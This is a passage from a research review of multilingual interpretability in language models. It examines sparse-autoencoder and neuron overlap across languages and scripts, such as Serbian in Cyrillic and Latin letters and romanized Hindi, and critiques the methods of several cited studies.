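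The last column converts each overlap into a number of features, assuming that every sentence activates 22, roughly the average at layer 31. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation share about seven more features than two unrelated sentences do, so some features respond to content in both languages. This overlap is highest in the lower-middle layers, at 0.57, and declines towards the output.

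The order of the rows depends partly on which languages Karne used. The wording comparison is in English, which the model probably handles best, and the language comparison is between two related Slavic languages. Serbian and Tamil would probably overlap less than Serbian and Russian.

The order was the same in two smaller Gemma 3 models and with a dictionary 16 times as wide. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, but the overlaps were lower. Changing only the script gave an average overlap of 0.48 in that model, so the 0.73 is specific to one model and its dictionaries. The 0.73 may also not apply to Hindi written in Latin letters, which is less common, whereas Serbian readers regularly see both scripts.

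Unrelated sentences are a lenient baseline. Two sentences about different floods might share features for disasters and damage, but Karne does not compare such pairs, so the 0.39 could reflect a shared topic more than a shared meaning.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) found that harder test examples can change results for low-resource languages. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, to recognise harmful requests in English and tested it in nine other languages. When the harmless requests closely resembled harmful ones, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource languages and by less than 0.04 in high-resource ones. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a harmful request above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same weakness could affect overlap scores for SAE features, although this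 result comes from a probe.

Overlap is also much lower when researchers compare only a shortlist of features. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compares the 20 features most useful for a classification task in each of several languages. The overlap between languages was often only 0.06 to 0.26, or about two to eight features out of 20. Many of the most useful features still worked across languages, so low overlap between shortlists is weak evidence that languages use separate features.

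A feature that fires in several languages does not necessarily have the same effect in each. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 22 features in Gemma 2 2B that recurred across four combinations of prompt and translation languages. Only one consistently improved translation when they strengthened it and harmed translation when they removed it.

### Features that miss the Serbian version

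Karne also tests the automatic labels of individual features by following each feature across versions of the same sentence. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" should fire on a sentence about an athlete in any language. One feature with this label fires on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin script, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic.

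The miss rates below show how often a feature that fired on both the English original and the reworded Russian did not fire on another version of the sentence.

| Layer | Reworded English (%) | Original Russian (%) | Serbian Latin (%) | Serbian Cyrillic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

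At layer 16, the features miss Serbian only slightly more often than Russian. By layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1%, about four times the rate for reworded English. The English rate falls with depth while the Serbian rates rise. The pattern was the same with labels written by Claude Sonnet and by Google's Gemini Flash Lite, so the choice of labelling model does not explain it.

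The gap at layer 16 may be small partly because the features there are more general. The selected features fire on about 22% of unrelated English sentences at that layer, compared with about 6% at layer 53. A feature that fires on a fifth of all sentences will often fire on the Serbian version whether or not the model has recognised the content. The 22% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 32%.

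### How the selection inflates the gap

The test favours English and Russian because every selected feature has already fired on a version in each of those languages. Suppose a feature fires on 80% of relevant sentences in each of English, Russian and Serbian, independently in each language, and always responds the same way to two wordings in the same language. Among the sentences where it fired in both English and Russian, it would always fire on the other English or Russian wording but miss 20% of the Serbian versions, even though it is equally reliable in all three languages.

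Real features are less clear-cut, but the bias is in the same direction, so Karne treats the sizes of the gaps between languages as upper bounds. Selecting features on Serbian and Russian, then testing them on English, would roughly show how much of the gap comes from the selection.

Karne used neither Serbian script to select features, so this bias does not explain the difference between them. At layer 53, the miss rate for Cyrillic is 1.35 times the rate for Latin (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). At layer 16, the ratio is 1.02, which is compatible with no difference. The two versions contain the same words in the same order, so translation quality cannot be the cause either.

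Serbian has a higher miss rate in Cyrillic than in Latin script in every topic group, so names probably don't explain the whole difference. A Serbian name in Latin letters often resembles its English spelling, which could help features for people and places. But the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin miss rates is still 1.14 in science and technology, where names matter less, compared with 1.21 in politics and law.

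### What a miss can mean

Karne counts only features active on a sentence's last token, usually a full stop, when the model has read the whole sentence. A feature for mice could fire on the Serbian word for mice and still count as a miss if it is no longer active at the last token. Checking every token would show whether the feature had fired earlier.

Some misses also have little to do with the concept in the label. Karne checked 60 of them by hand. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners but missed the Serbian Cyrillic version. That miss does not necessarily mean the model failed to recognise anything about emergencies.

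Karne was the only annotator for this check and did not examine a matching sample of sentences on which the features did fire in Serbian. The labelled concept may also be absent from many of those sentences, so the 58% cannot be used to correct the miss rates.

A more general feature may also have fired instead. Karne suggests this could happen when the model is less certain about less familiar text. The Serbian sentence about the skier might activate a feature for sport instead of the one for Olympic athletes. Some detail would be lost, but the model would still represent the subject. Karne did not examine which features fired instead. The dictionary could also be the problem if it was trained on too little Serbian text.

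The opposite substitution, of a specific feature for a general one, happens within English. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the problem of feature absorption, in which, for example, a mathematics feature stays off because a more specific algebra feature fires. Training encourages this because using one feature is sparser than using two. If a dictionary had a feature for sport in Slavic languages, it could absorb a general sport feature in the same way. The general feature would then stay off on Serbian text about sport, even though the model had represented the topic.

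Tian and colleagues also show that features often fail to fire on similar text even in the same language. They gave a language model examples that activate a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and counted how often the feature fired on the new text. They tested 2,061 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 that scored highest on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer.

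These failures do not seem to be due to poor imitations. Human judges who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, so miss rates from dictionaries of different widths are not directly comparable.

### Training text or token fragmentation

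Karne attributes the pattern to how much text the model has seen in each form. Russian accounts for 6–7% of recent Common Crawl pages, far less than English, and Serbian for about 0.2–0.27%. An estimate published in 2016 puts Serbian at roughly 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates at layer 53 follow the same order. The script estimate is the weakest part of this evidence, because *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne's own earlier study, describes the two scripts as about equally common in everyday life.

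Token fragmentation gives the same order. Gemma's tokenizer averages 1.24 tokens per word for the English originals, 1.88 for Russian, 1.98 for Serbian Latin and 2.26 for Serbian Cyrillic. Scarce text and fragmentation are hard to separate as explanations because they usually occur together.

Karne tested the effect of fragmentation by comparing the Latin and Cyrillic versions of each Serbian sentence. Sentences with more extra tokens in Cyrillic had slightly less overlap between their two active sets, but the correlation was only −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in overlap. This is good evidence that fragmentation has little effect on the average overlap across layers, but Karne does not report the same test for the miss rates. A comparison at layer 53, where the scripts differ most, could show whether the features tend to miss the sentences that are most fragmented in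 Cyrillic.

Even if training text is the cause, Serbian is a mild test. Its share of web pages is at least four times that of Tamil and more than 60 times that of Kinyarwanda. Serbian is also related to Russian, a much larger language, which could help the model learn Serbian vocabulary and grammar. Features might more often miss a language with less text and no large relative, but Karne has not tested such a language.

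### Larger models share more

The gap is wider in smaller models. The table compares three Gemma 3 models at about 85% of their depth, using Gemini's labels throughout.

| Model | Layer | Reworded English missed (%) | Serbian missed, average of both scripts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 5.9 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41 | 10.0 | 32.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 7.9 | 26.3 |

The comparison is rough because each model has its own dictionary and set of selected features, but the fall in the Serbian rate is large. *One Language, Two Scripts* found a related trend with 30 sentences. Overlap between the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence rose from 0.50 in a model with 270 million parameters to 0.65 in the 27B model. Overlap between unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. The gap between the two therefore grew from 0.08 to 0.44, mostly because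 larger models represented unrelated sentences more differently.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. When researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The comparison of shared features used English paragraphs and their translations into French and Chinese. The result suggests that larger models share more features between languages, but all three languages have plenty of text, so it leaves open whether larger models share as much with a language such as Khmer.

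### Weaker firing and absent firing

A feature can respond more weakly to a translation without turning off. Miss rates count only features whose activation falls below their threshold, so they don't measure smaller declines. A typical active feature in Gemma 3 27B has an activation 1.67 times its threshold, so it would stay on after a 30% drop but turn off after a drop of more than about 40%.

Some of the features missed in Serbian could therefore be responding in the same way, but too weakly to reach the threshold. Measuring how far below the threshold each one was would help distinguish a weak response from none. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) finds similar weakening along a direction for harmfulness. Activations along this direction are smaller in lower-resource languages, but they still separate harmful from harmless requests.

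Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the strength of SAE features in ten languages. They use Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries for all 26 layers. Their high-resource group is English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian, and their medium-to-low-resource group is Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam. If $\bar{A}$ is a group's mean activation at a layer, the gap is

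$$\frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{medium-low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}} \times 100$$

The gap is 18.06% at layer 0, peaks at 26.27% at layer 6 and is 19.89% at layer 25. A mean cannot show whether the features fire more weakly or less often. A 20% gap could mean that every feature fires at 80% of its usual strength, or that a fifth of the activations disappear and the rest are unchanged.

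### Phrases chosen because they fire in English

The larger problem is how Sin and colleagues chose the phrases. For each feature, they took English text that activated it at more than 80% of its maximum and kept the token with the strongest activation, plus three tokens on either side. They then machine-translated these seven-token phrases into the other nine languages. Because they selected the English phrases for high activation, almost any change to the text, even a rewording in English, would lower it. Choosing phrases that strongly activate a feature in Malayalam and translating them into English might make English look weak.

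Including English in the high-resource group could produce a gap by itself. Suppose a feature activated at exactly half its English strength in all nine translated languages. The high-resource group, with English at 1 and four languages at 0.5, would average 0.6, and the other group would average 0.5, which is 17% lower. The paper lists English in the high-resource group but elsewhere calls it the reference language, so the average may not include it.

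Comparing each language with English separately avoids this problem. In the paper's appendix, the average ratio of a translation's activation to the English activation ranges from 0.05 to 0.57 and is lowest in Malayalam and Marathi. The choice of phrases favored English, so low ratios are expected even for the closest language. The differences among the nine translated languages are more informative because none of them had that advantage. Ratios this low also seem to imply a gap between the groups larger than 26%, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures.

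Translation quality could explain some of these differences. A seven-token phrase may start mid-clause and give a translation system little context, and Sin and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more common for the medium-to-low-resource languages. A mistranslated Malayalam phrase should not activate the original feature, so we would learn nothing about Gemma when it doesn't. Karne's professional translations largely avoid this problem.

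Token fragmentation may also matter. In a separate comparison of the model's raw activations, Sin and colleagues average over all tokens in a phrase. If they did the same with the SAE features, longer token sequences would dilute the result. A feature that fires at strength 14 on only one token averages 2 over a seven-token phrase, but 1 over a 14-token translation. The paper does not report activations adjusted for the number of tokens.

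Sin and colleagues also did not limit the test to features that represent meanings. A feature for an English spelling or a particular English word should not fire on Hindi text, so it would lower the Hindi average even if every concept feature worked perfectly. It might remain partly active in Spanish or Italian, which share an alphabet and many word parts with English. Limiting the analysis to features that also fire on natural text in other languages would give a fairer comparison.

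Languages whose activations fall further short of English also tend to score lower on tests. Across the languages, the shortfall has a correlation of about −0.95 with accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions, and similar correlations with accuracy on two other tests. A lack of training text could cause both the weak activations and the low scores. It could also make the machine translations worse, which would strengthen the correlation without any contribution from the model's features.

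### Fine-tuning for stronger activation

Sin and colleagues tested whether raising the activations would improve the model. They fine-tuned it to bring the activations for each translation closer to those for the English phrase, with a penalty for changing the English activations. At layer 20, activation in Malayalam rose by 88%, while activation in English stayed at about 90% of its original strength. The increase shows that the training met its objective, but measuring the effect on the model's ability requires separate tests.

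| Test in Malayalam | Before (%) | After (%) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 26.34 | 27.77 | 2,497 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 29.05 | 25.10 | 12,414 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 29.44 | 27.03 | 6,019 |

The paper's abstract describes "modest but consistent improvements", but only ARC-Challenge improved, by 1.44 points. Questions in these tests generally have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and all six results are close to that. Treating the runs before and after fine-tuning as independent samples gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference on ARC-Challenge, so the gain could be due to chance.

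The losses are harder to dismiss as noise, since by the same calculation the drop is about three standard errors on HellaSwag and about seven on MMLU. Making the features fire more strongly in Malayalam did not give the model more usable knowledge of the language, and may have damaged what it had. This is evidence against weak activation as the main cause of Gemma's poor performance in Malayalam, although a different training objective might work better.

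## Changing the script or the word order

When Karne converted a Serbian sentence from Cyrillic to Latin letters, most of its active features stayed the same. Verma and colleagues made a similar change in nine languages but looked only at features and neurons that seemed specific to particular languages, and most of those changed. If features that seem language-specific often depend on script, counting them gives weak evidence that a model recognises Khmer or Amharic as a language.

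Researchers have studied script features since the early work on sparse autoencoders. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied features for Arabic and Hebrew script. Ablating the Arabic feature made a small model worse at predicting Arabic letters. A second model, trained from a different random seed, had a very similar Arabic feature, with an activation correlation of 0.91. In Tiny Aya, Cohere Labs classed 975 features as script-specific and only 226 as language-specific.

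### Writing Hindi in Latin letters

Verma and colleagues used parallel sentences from FLORES+ in Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Spanish and English. They used software to romanize, or respell in Latin letters, the languages written in other scripts. Where possible, they made two versions, one with diacritics (marks such as the line in *ā*) and one without.

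They then selected language-associated neurons with LAPE and SAE features with SAE-LAPE, separately for the original text and each romanized version. Their form of SAE-LAPE assigns a feature to every language in which its activation probability is at least 80% of its highest probability in any language. They tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

The Jaccard overlap between the original and romanized selections was typically below 0.3 for both neurons and SAE features, averaging about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Only Spanish, which already uses Latin letters, had a higher overlap. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap for neurons peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9, while the overlap for SAE features stayed low at every layer. Verma and colleagues argue that different input tokens cannot fully explain why the selections remain separate beyond the early layers.

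Overlap between the romanized languages and English was near zero, so romanized Hindi does not simply activate the features selected for English. However, the selection method makes low overlap likely because it favours features whose activity differs between languages. English may also have few selected features, as Andrylie and colleagues found in their counts. That would limit the overlap even if romanized Hindi shared all of them.

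Comparing the two romanized versions is more revealing because both use Latin letters. The features selected for them overlapped only slightly more than those selected for the original and romanized text. A feature that detects the script should fire on both romanized versions, and so should one that identifies the language. Many of the selected features must therefore respond to finer token patterns, or be so close to the selection cutoff that a small change in spelling removes them.

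### How selecting features again lowers the overlap

A unit selected for one language can lose that selection even if the text in that language has not changed. Verma and colleagues list neurons that are selected for English only when the other languages are in their original scripts, although the English sentences are the same in every run. A neuron that fires on Latin letters can look specific to English when Hindi is in Devanagari and Russian is in Cyrillic. When Hindi and Russian are also written in Latin letters, the neuron fires on all three languages and no longer looks specific to English.

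The fixed cutoffs can also exaggerate a change. SAE-LAPE requires a feature to fire on at least 10% of tokens, so a feature that fires on 12% in Devanagari and 9% in romanized Hindi would be missing from the romanized selection, although it still fires at three-quarters of its original rate. Token fragmentation could cause a drop of this size, because romanization changes how many tokens each word takes.

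A study could avoid both problems by selecting the features once, on the original text, and then measuring how often each one fires on the romanized text. This would also distinguish features that stop firing from those that only fire less often.

### Shuffling the words

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within each sentence, which keeps the script and most of the tokens but disrupts the grammar. The selected units changed much less than after romanization. In Llama 3.2 1B, overlap with the original selection was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic. The paper reports an overall overlap of about 0.60 under shuffling. The selection procedure can therefore give fairly stable results, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the much lower overlap after romanization.

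The overlap between SAE features was lower for several Latin-script languages than for languages with distinctive scripts, possibly because a single Thai letter is enough to identify Thai, whereas a feature for French may need several tokens in sequence, which shuffling can break up. But neurons showed no such drop, and neither did SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, so the pattern may be specific to the Llama dictionary.

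The high figures for Chinese, Japanese and Thai may also have a simpler cause in how the text was divided into words. These languages are normally written without spaces between words, and Verma and colleagues do not explain how they divided the text. If they split it at spaces, reordering the words would have left many sentences almost unchanged. This cannot explain the results for Korean, Russian and Bulgarian, which are written with spaces.

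Shuffling words shows that most of the selected units depend little on word order, but not whether they detect a script or a language. A shuffled Russian sentence is still recognisably Russian, so a true language-identity feature should fire on it too.

### Units that survive romanization

The units selected in both scripts are the best candidates for features of the language itself. Verma and colleagues studied what these units encode using lang2vec, a resource that describes languages by family, grammar and sound system. For each unit, they fitted a regression to predict these properties from the unit's average activation in each language, and scored it on languages not used in the fit.

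In Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, neurons and SAE features selected in both the original and romanized scripts predicted the properties better than those selected in only one script. Neurons selected both before and after the words were shuffled did about as well as other neurons, while SAE features selected both times did worse than other SAE features.

Russian and Bulgarian are the only Slavic languages in the romanization experiment and the only languages in it written in Cyrillic, so a Cyrillic detector would also predict the Slavic family. This should give script detectors an advantage on part of this test. Units selected only in the original script still scored lower, which strengthens the result.

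The main weakness is the small number of languages. If the regressions used the same 11 languages as the romanization test, each of the five rounds would leave out only two or three. Each unit's score is also its best result among many properties, so some high scores could be due to chance. Repeating the test with shuffled language labels would show how high scores can get by chance.

### Ablations on neurons

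Verma and colleagues tested whether these units affect the model's output, but only with raw neurons, so their experiments are indirect evidence about SAE features. On English text, they replaced the activations of selected neurons with those neurons' average values on Hindi text, and did the reverse on Hindi text. The table shows the resulting perplexity as a multiple of its normal value.

| Model | Text | Neurons selected in both scripts | Neurons selected only in the original script |
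|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Hindi | 1.06 | 7.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | English | 0.90 | 5.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Hindi | 2.23 | 0.68 |

In five of the six rows, replacing neurons selected only in the original script had the larger effect. Where the value fell to 0.31, the model had often switched from Hindi to English, which is easier for it to predict, so the fall is not an improvement. These neurons appear to help keep the output in its language and script.

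The paper's main text concludes that neurons unaffected by changes in script or word order matter most for generation. But the romanization results mostly suggest the opposite, and the appendix concludes from them that script-related neurons are the most important.

The main text's conclusion fits the shuffling results better. Zeroing the neurons that survived shuffling raised Llama 3.2 1B's perplexity on Hindi to 2.79 times its normal value, compared with 1.06 times for the same number of random neurons. The model also began to mix Devanagari and Latin letters within words. Neurons that don't depend on word order can therefore be closely tied to script.

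The sizes of these effects are doubtful. The reported changes imply a normal Hindi perplexity of more than 1,000 in Llama 3.2 1B, but Andrylie and colleagues measured 9.9 in the same model, so the two groups must have calculated it very differently. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing random neurons produced perplexities from 0.15 to 3.15 times the normal value, which makes the shuffling results for that model especially hard to interpret.

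### Whether the models understand romanized text

Low overlap after romanization could mean that the model represents each script separately, or only that romanized text is unfamiliar to it. To test this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate original and romanized sentences into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference in meaning. The table gives the scores for the original text first, then for the romanized text.

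| Language | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.77 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| Marathi | 0.46 / 0.10 | 0.66 / 0.23 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.47 / 0.07 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.53 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.19 |

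Verma and colleagues conclude that the models understand romanized text but process it separately. The argument is convincing for Russian, which Gemma 2 9B translates almost as well in Latin letters as in Cyrillic. It is weaker for Hindi and fails for Urdu, Korean and Japanese, where even the larger models lose most of their ability. It also does little to support the main results from Llama 3.2 1B, which translates romanized Hindi very poorly.

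A model may translate text well even if the text is unfamiliar. For example, it may translate badly misspelled English correctly while the misspellings activate features of their own. Average overlap rises from 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B to 0.25 in Llama 3 8B, and the larger model also translates romanized text much better. This is consistent with unfamiliarity reducing overlap, but other differences between the two models could also explain the rise. Comparing overlap with translation scores language by language would be a better test.

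Karne objects that the romanized text is largely synthetic, so the experiment changes both the script and how natural the text is. Romanization software can also lose information. Urdu usually omits short vowels, and a letter-by-letter conversion cannot restore them. The general Latin conversion in ICU, the software library that Verma and colleagues used, gives Chinese characters their Mandarin pronunciation even in Japanese text, so Tokyo becomes *dōng jīng*. If they used this setting, part of their romanized Japanese was meaningless.

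### Why Serbian gave a different result

The overlaps of 0.73 for Serbian and below 0.3 for romanized text conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different sets of features. Karne compared every feature active at the end of a sentence, whereas Verma and colleagues compared only units selected for their association with particular languages. The selected units can change almost completely while most active features stay the same.

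Karne's method may also miss some script features because it usually measures at the final full stop, where a feature that fires only on Cyrillic letters would not fire. Verma and colleagues would count such a feature if it fired often enough elsewhere. However, the full stop cannot explain the whole overlap, because unrelated sentences also end with one and share far fewer features.

The models differ as well. The 0.73 comes from Gemma 3 27B. Llama 3.1 8B gave 0.48, which is closer to the 0.25 that Verma and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. Karne's dictionaries also reconstruct the residual stream, while those used by Verma and colleagues reconstruct the output of the feed-forward network in a single layer.

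Some features seem to activate for Serbian in both scripts. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts had an average feature overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences. The sentences in both comparisons had different meanings, so the gap probably reflects features for Serbian or for something broader, such as Slavic grammar. The gap was smaller in the 27B model, where the overlaps were about 0.21 and 0.16.

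Research without sparse autoencoders also suggests that models handle script partly separately from language. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied Hindi and Arabic in their usual scripts and in Latin letters. Adding a single direction at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B could switch the output script while largely preserving the meaning. A direction calculated from Hindi and Arabic also switched the output to Latin letters for most of the other languages they tested with non-Latin scripts, including ones written in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai.

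Gurgurov and colleagues then looked for the components responsible by copying the activity of five attention heads, which move information between tokens, from a run on Devanagari text into a run on romanized Hindi. Doing this at every step switched all outputs to Devanagari, while copying five random heads switched none. The experiment tests which script the model writes in, not whether it reads both scripts with the same features.

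*Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of research on converting text between scripts, reports stronger evidence of shared meaning. It describes experiments by Saji and colleagues as showing that models encode concepts identically in native script and romanized text. That finding is compatible with the results of Verma and colleagues, because SAE-LAPE removes most features for particular concepts.

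### An experiment that could separate the explanations

No study has yet applied both measures to both kinds of text.

| Features compared | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin letters | Languages in their own script and romanized |
|---|---|---|
| All active features | 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B | Not measured |
| Selected language features | Not measured | Typically below 0.3 in models up to 9B |

Researchers could fill all four cells using one model, one dictionary and the same token positions. If the selected features also changed between the two Serbian scripts, unfamiliar text could not be the main cause, because both scripts are in everyday use. If the features stayed the same in Serbian but changed in romanized Hindi, unfamiliarity would be the more likely explanation. High overlap across all active features in romanized Hindi would show that the change was limited to a small part of the model's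 activity.

The test would be stronger if it used romanized Hindi written by people. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, so a model has probably seen more of their spellings than of the diacritic-marked spellings a program produces. If human spellings gave a much higher overlap than the program's, familiarity would matter more than the script.

### Consequences for counting features in low-resource languages

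When a language has its own script, features that seem to identify the language may only detect its letters. A Khmer-script detector would fire on nearly all Khmer text and almost nothing else, so it would pass most tests for a Khmer-specific feature. The model could learn this detector without learning much Khmer vocabulary or grammar. A high count of Khmer-specific features would then be poor evidence that scarce training text produces more language-identity features.

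Kinyarwanda and Fijian use Latin letters, so they have no script detectors of their own. A feature that identifies either language has to respond to its words, grammar or typical letter sequences, and a model trained on very little text in the language may not learn these. Such a language could have no identity features. Comparing its number of identity features with that of Khmer, which has its own script, would measure the difference in script as well as any difference in what the model has learned.

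A language written in Latin script can still have many language-specific features. Vietnamese had more than Russian in Llama 3.2 1B, and Irish had the most in Tiny Aya. Vietnamese combines diacritics in unusual ways, which may make its tokens almost as distinctive as those of a separate script. Irish spelling is less unusual in this way, so token patterns are a less obvious explanation for its high count.

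Romanizing Khmer text would be a weak test of whether a Khmer feature responds to the language or the script. If the feature stopped firing, it might be a script detector, or the model might process romanized Khmer poorly. English words written in Khmer letters could be a clearer test, because a feature that fired on them as strongly as on ordinary Khmer would almost certainly be responding to the script. For Amharic, researchers could use natural text in Tigrinya, which shares its script.

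Some low-resource languages also have two scripts in real use, which would allow a test closer to Karne's. FLORES-200 includes Kashmiri in Arabic script and Devanagari, and Acehnese and Central Kanuri in Arabic and Latin script. The wording of the two versions may differ, and a model may handle one script much better than the other. Even so, if a feature fired throughout both versions of Kashmiri but not on Urdu or Hindi, that would be good evidence that it encodes language identity independently of script.

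## Models trained on controlled mixtures of languages

Khmer differs from English in script, grammar and tokenization as well as in how much text exists, so comparing the two languages within one trained model cannot isolate the effect of scarcity. A closer test is to train several models from scratch and vary only the amount of each language in the training data. Harrasse and colleagues did this with English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, then studied the models with cross-layer transcoders.

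### Five languages at set shares

The researchers trained four 12-layer models, each with about 178 million parameters, on web text, and four smaller 4-layer models on translated short stories. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the training text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. The table applies these shares to the 3.55 billion tokens the paper lists for each 12-layer model.

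| English share (%) | Share of each other language (%) | Tokens in each other language (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 710 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 444 |
| 70 | 7.5 | 266 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 89 |

All the models use one tokenizer, trained on equal amounts of text in the five languages, and the transcoders were trained on activations sampled equally across those languages. An English-heavy tokenizer or dictionary therefore cannot explain the results, although it might explain those of most studies of public models.

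The total amount of training data is fixed, so adding English means removing Arabic, and either could cause a change in the model's features.

### Where features are shared

Harrasse and colleagues averaged the entropy score over each layer's features, giving more weight to features that fire more often. In all four 12-layer models, the average was fairly low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again towards the output. A further 12-layer model, trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English, showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Shared features in the middle layers therefore don't depend on having English, or any other dominant language, in the training text.

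Model depth seems to affect how scores vary across layers. In the 4-layer models, all layers had similar scores. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same rise and fall as the 12-layer models, apart from a jump at the last layer that the researchers attributed to weakly active features.

The late decline could come from a few very frequent language-specific features, even if most features in those layers were shared, because the average weights each feature by how often it fires. A feature that fires on half of all tokens counts 500 times as much as one that fires on one token in a thousand.

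The researchers also traced which features contributed to particular predictions. When the next word was a content word, as in a list of the seasons, the middle-layer features were mostly shared across languages, even when English made up 90% of the training mixture. Predictions of prepositions and determiners relied on language-specific features throughout. A model might therefore benefit from shared features when predicting nouns in a low-resource language but still have to learn the function words from text in that language.

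### Fewer frequent features for the dominant language

In the late layers, each language has a few features that fire on 50% to 100% of its tokens. These are the closest thing in the models to language-identity features. They are mostly inactive at the start of a sequence, where the first letters could belong to English, French or German.

Turning off one language's late features on a prompt and adding those of another language, using activations from a translated prompt, sharply raised the answer in the new language in the model's ranking. Making it the top prediction usually required further changes or a search for the right strength. Adding and removing selected features in Gemma 3 4B had almost no such effect, but that experiment used a much larger model and a different method of choosing features.

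Harrasse and colleagues report that the dominant language has fewer of these frequent features than the others, both in their own models and in Llama. They suggest that English acts as a default, so the model needs less signal to produce it. This finding agrees with the low English counts in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2, and is better evidence than those counts because the transcoders were trained on balanced text.

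This still only partly supports the idea that scarce languages get more identity features. Dominance may lower a language's count without scarcity raising other languages' counts. Separating the two effects would require comparing the number of Arabic features when Arabic is 20% of the text with the number when it is 2.5%, but the paper compares the dominant language with the rest. A count of frequent features may also miss many narrow English ones, as with SAE-LAPE's 10% filter.

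Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, make a second comparison, using neurons instead of dictionary features. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, about 80% English and 20% Finnish, with a tokenizer trained on balanced text. They scored each neuron by how well its average activation on a sentence identifies the sentence's language. The score, average precision, is about 0.5 for a neuron with no information about language and 1 for a perfect detector. These are the counts for the model trained without translated sentence pairs, out of 132,096 neurons.

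| Minimum average precision | Finnish neurons | English neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4,666 | 3,448 |
| 0.90 | 496 | 317 |
| 0.95 | 134 | 92 |
| 0.99 | 16 | 8 |

Finnish, the minority language, has more neurons than English at every threshold, as it does in three other models trained with up to 5% translated pairs. However, Finnish also has far more word endings than English, which could make it easier to detect. Training a model on 80% Finnish and 20% English would show whether the larger count is due to the language's smaller share of the training data or to Finnish itself.

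### Overlap with English features

As English's share of the training data rose from 20% to 90%, the overlap between the other languages' frequent features and those of English rose from about 77% to 84%. Harrasse and colleagues interpret this as the languages converging towards an English-dominated set of features. At 20% English, the other four languages overlapped more with one another (89% on average) than with English, but this difference had nearly disappeared at 90% English.

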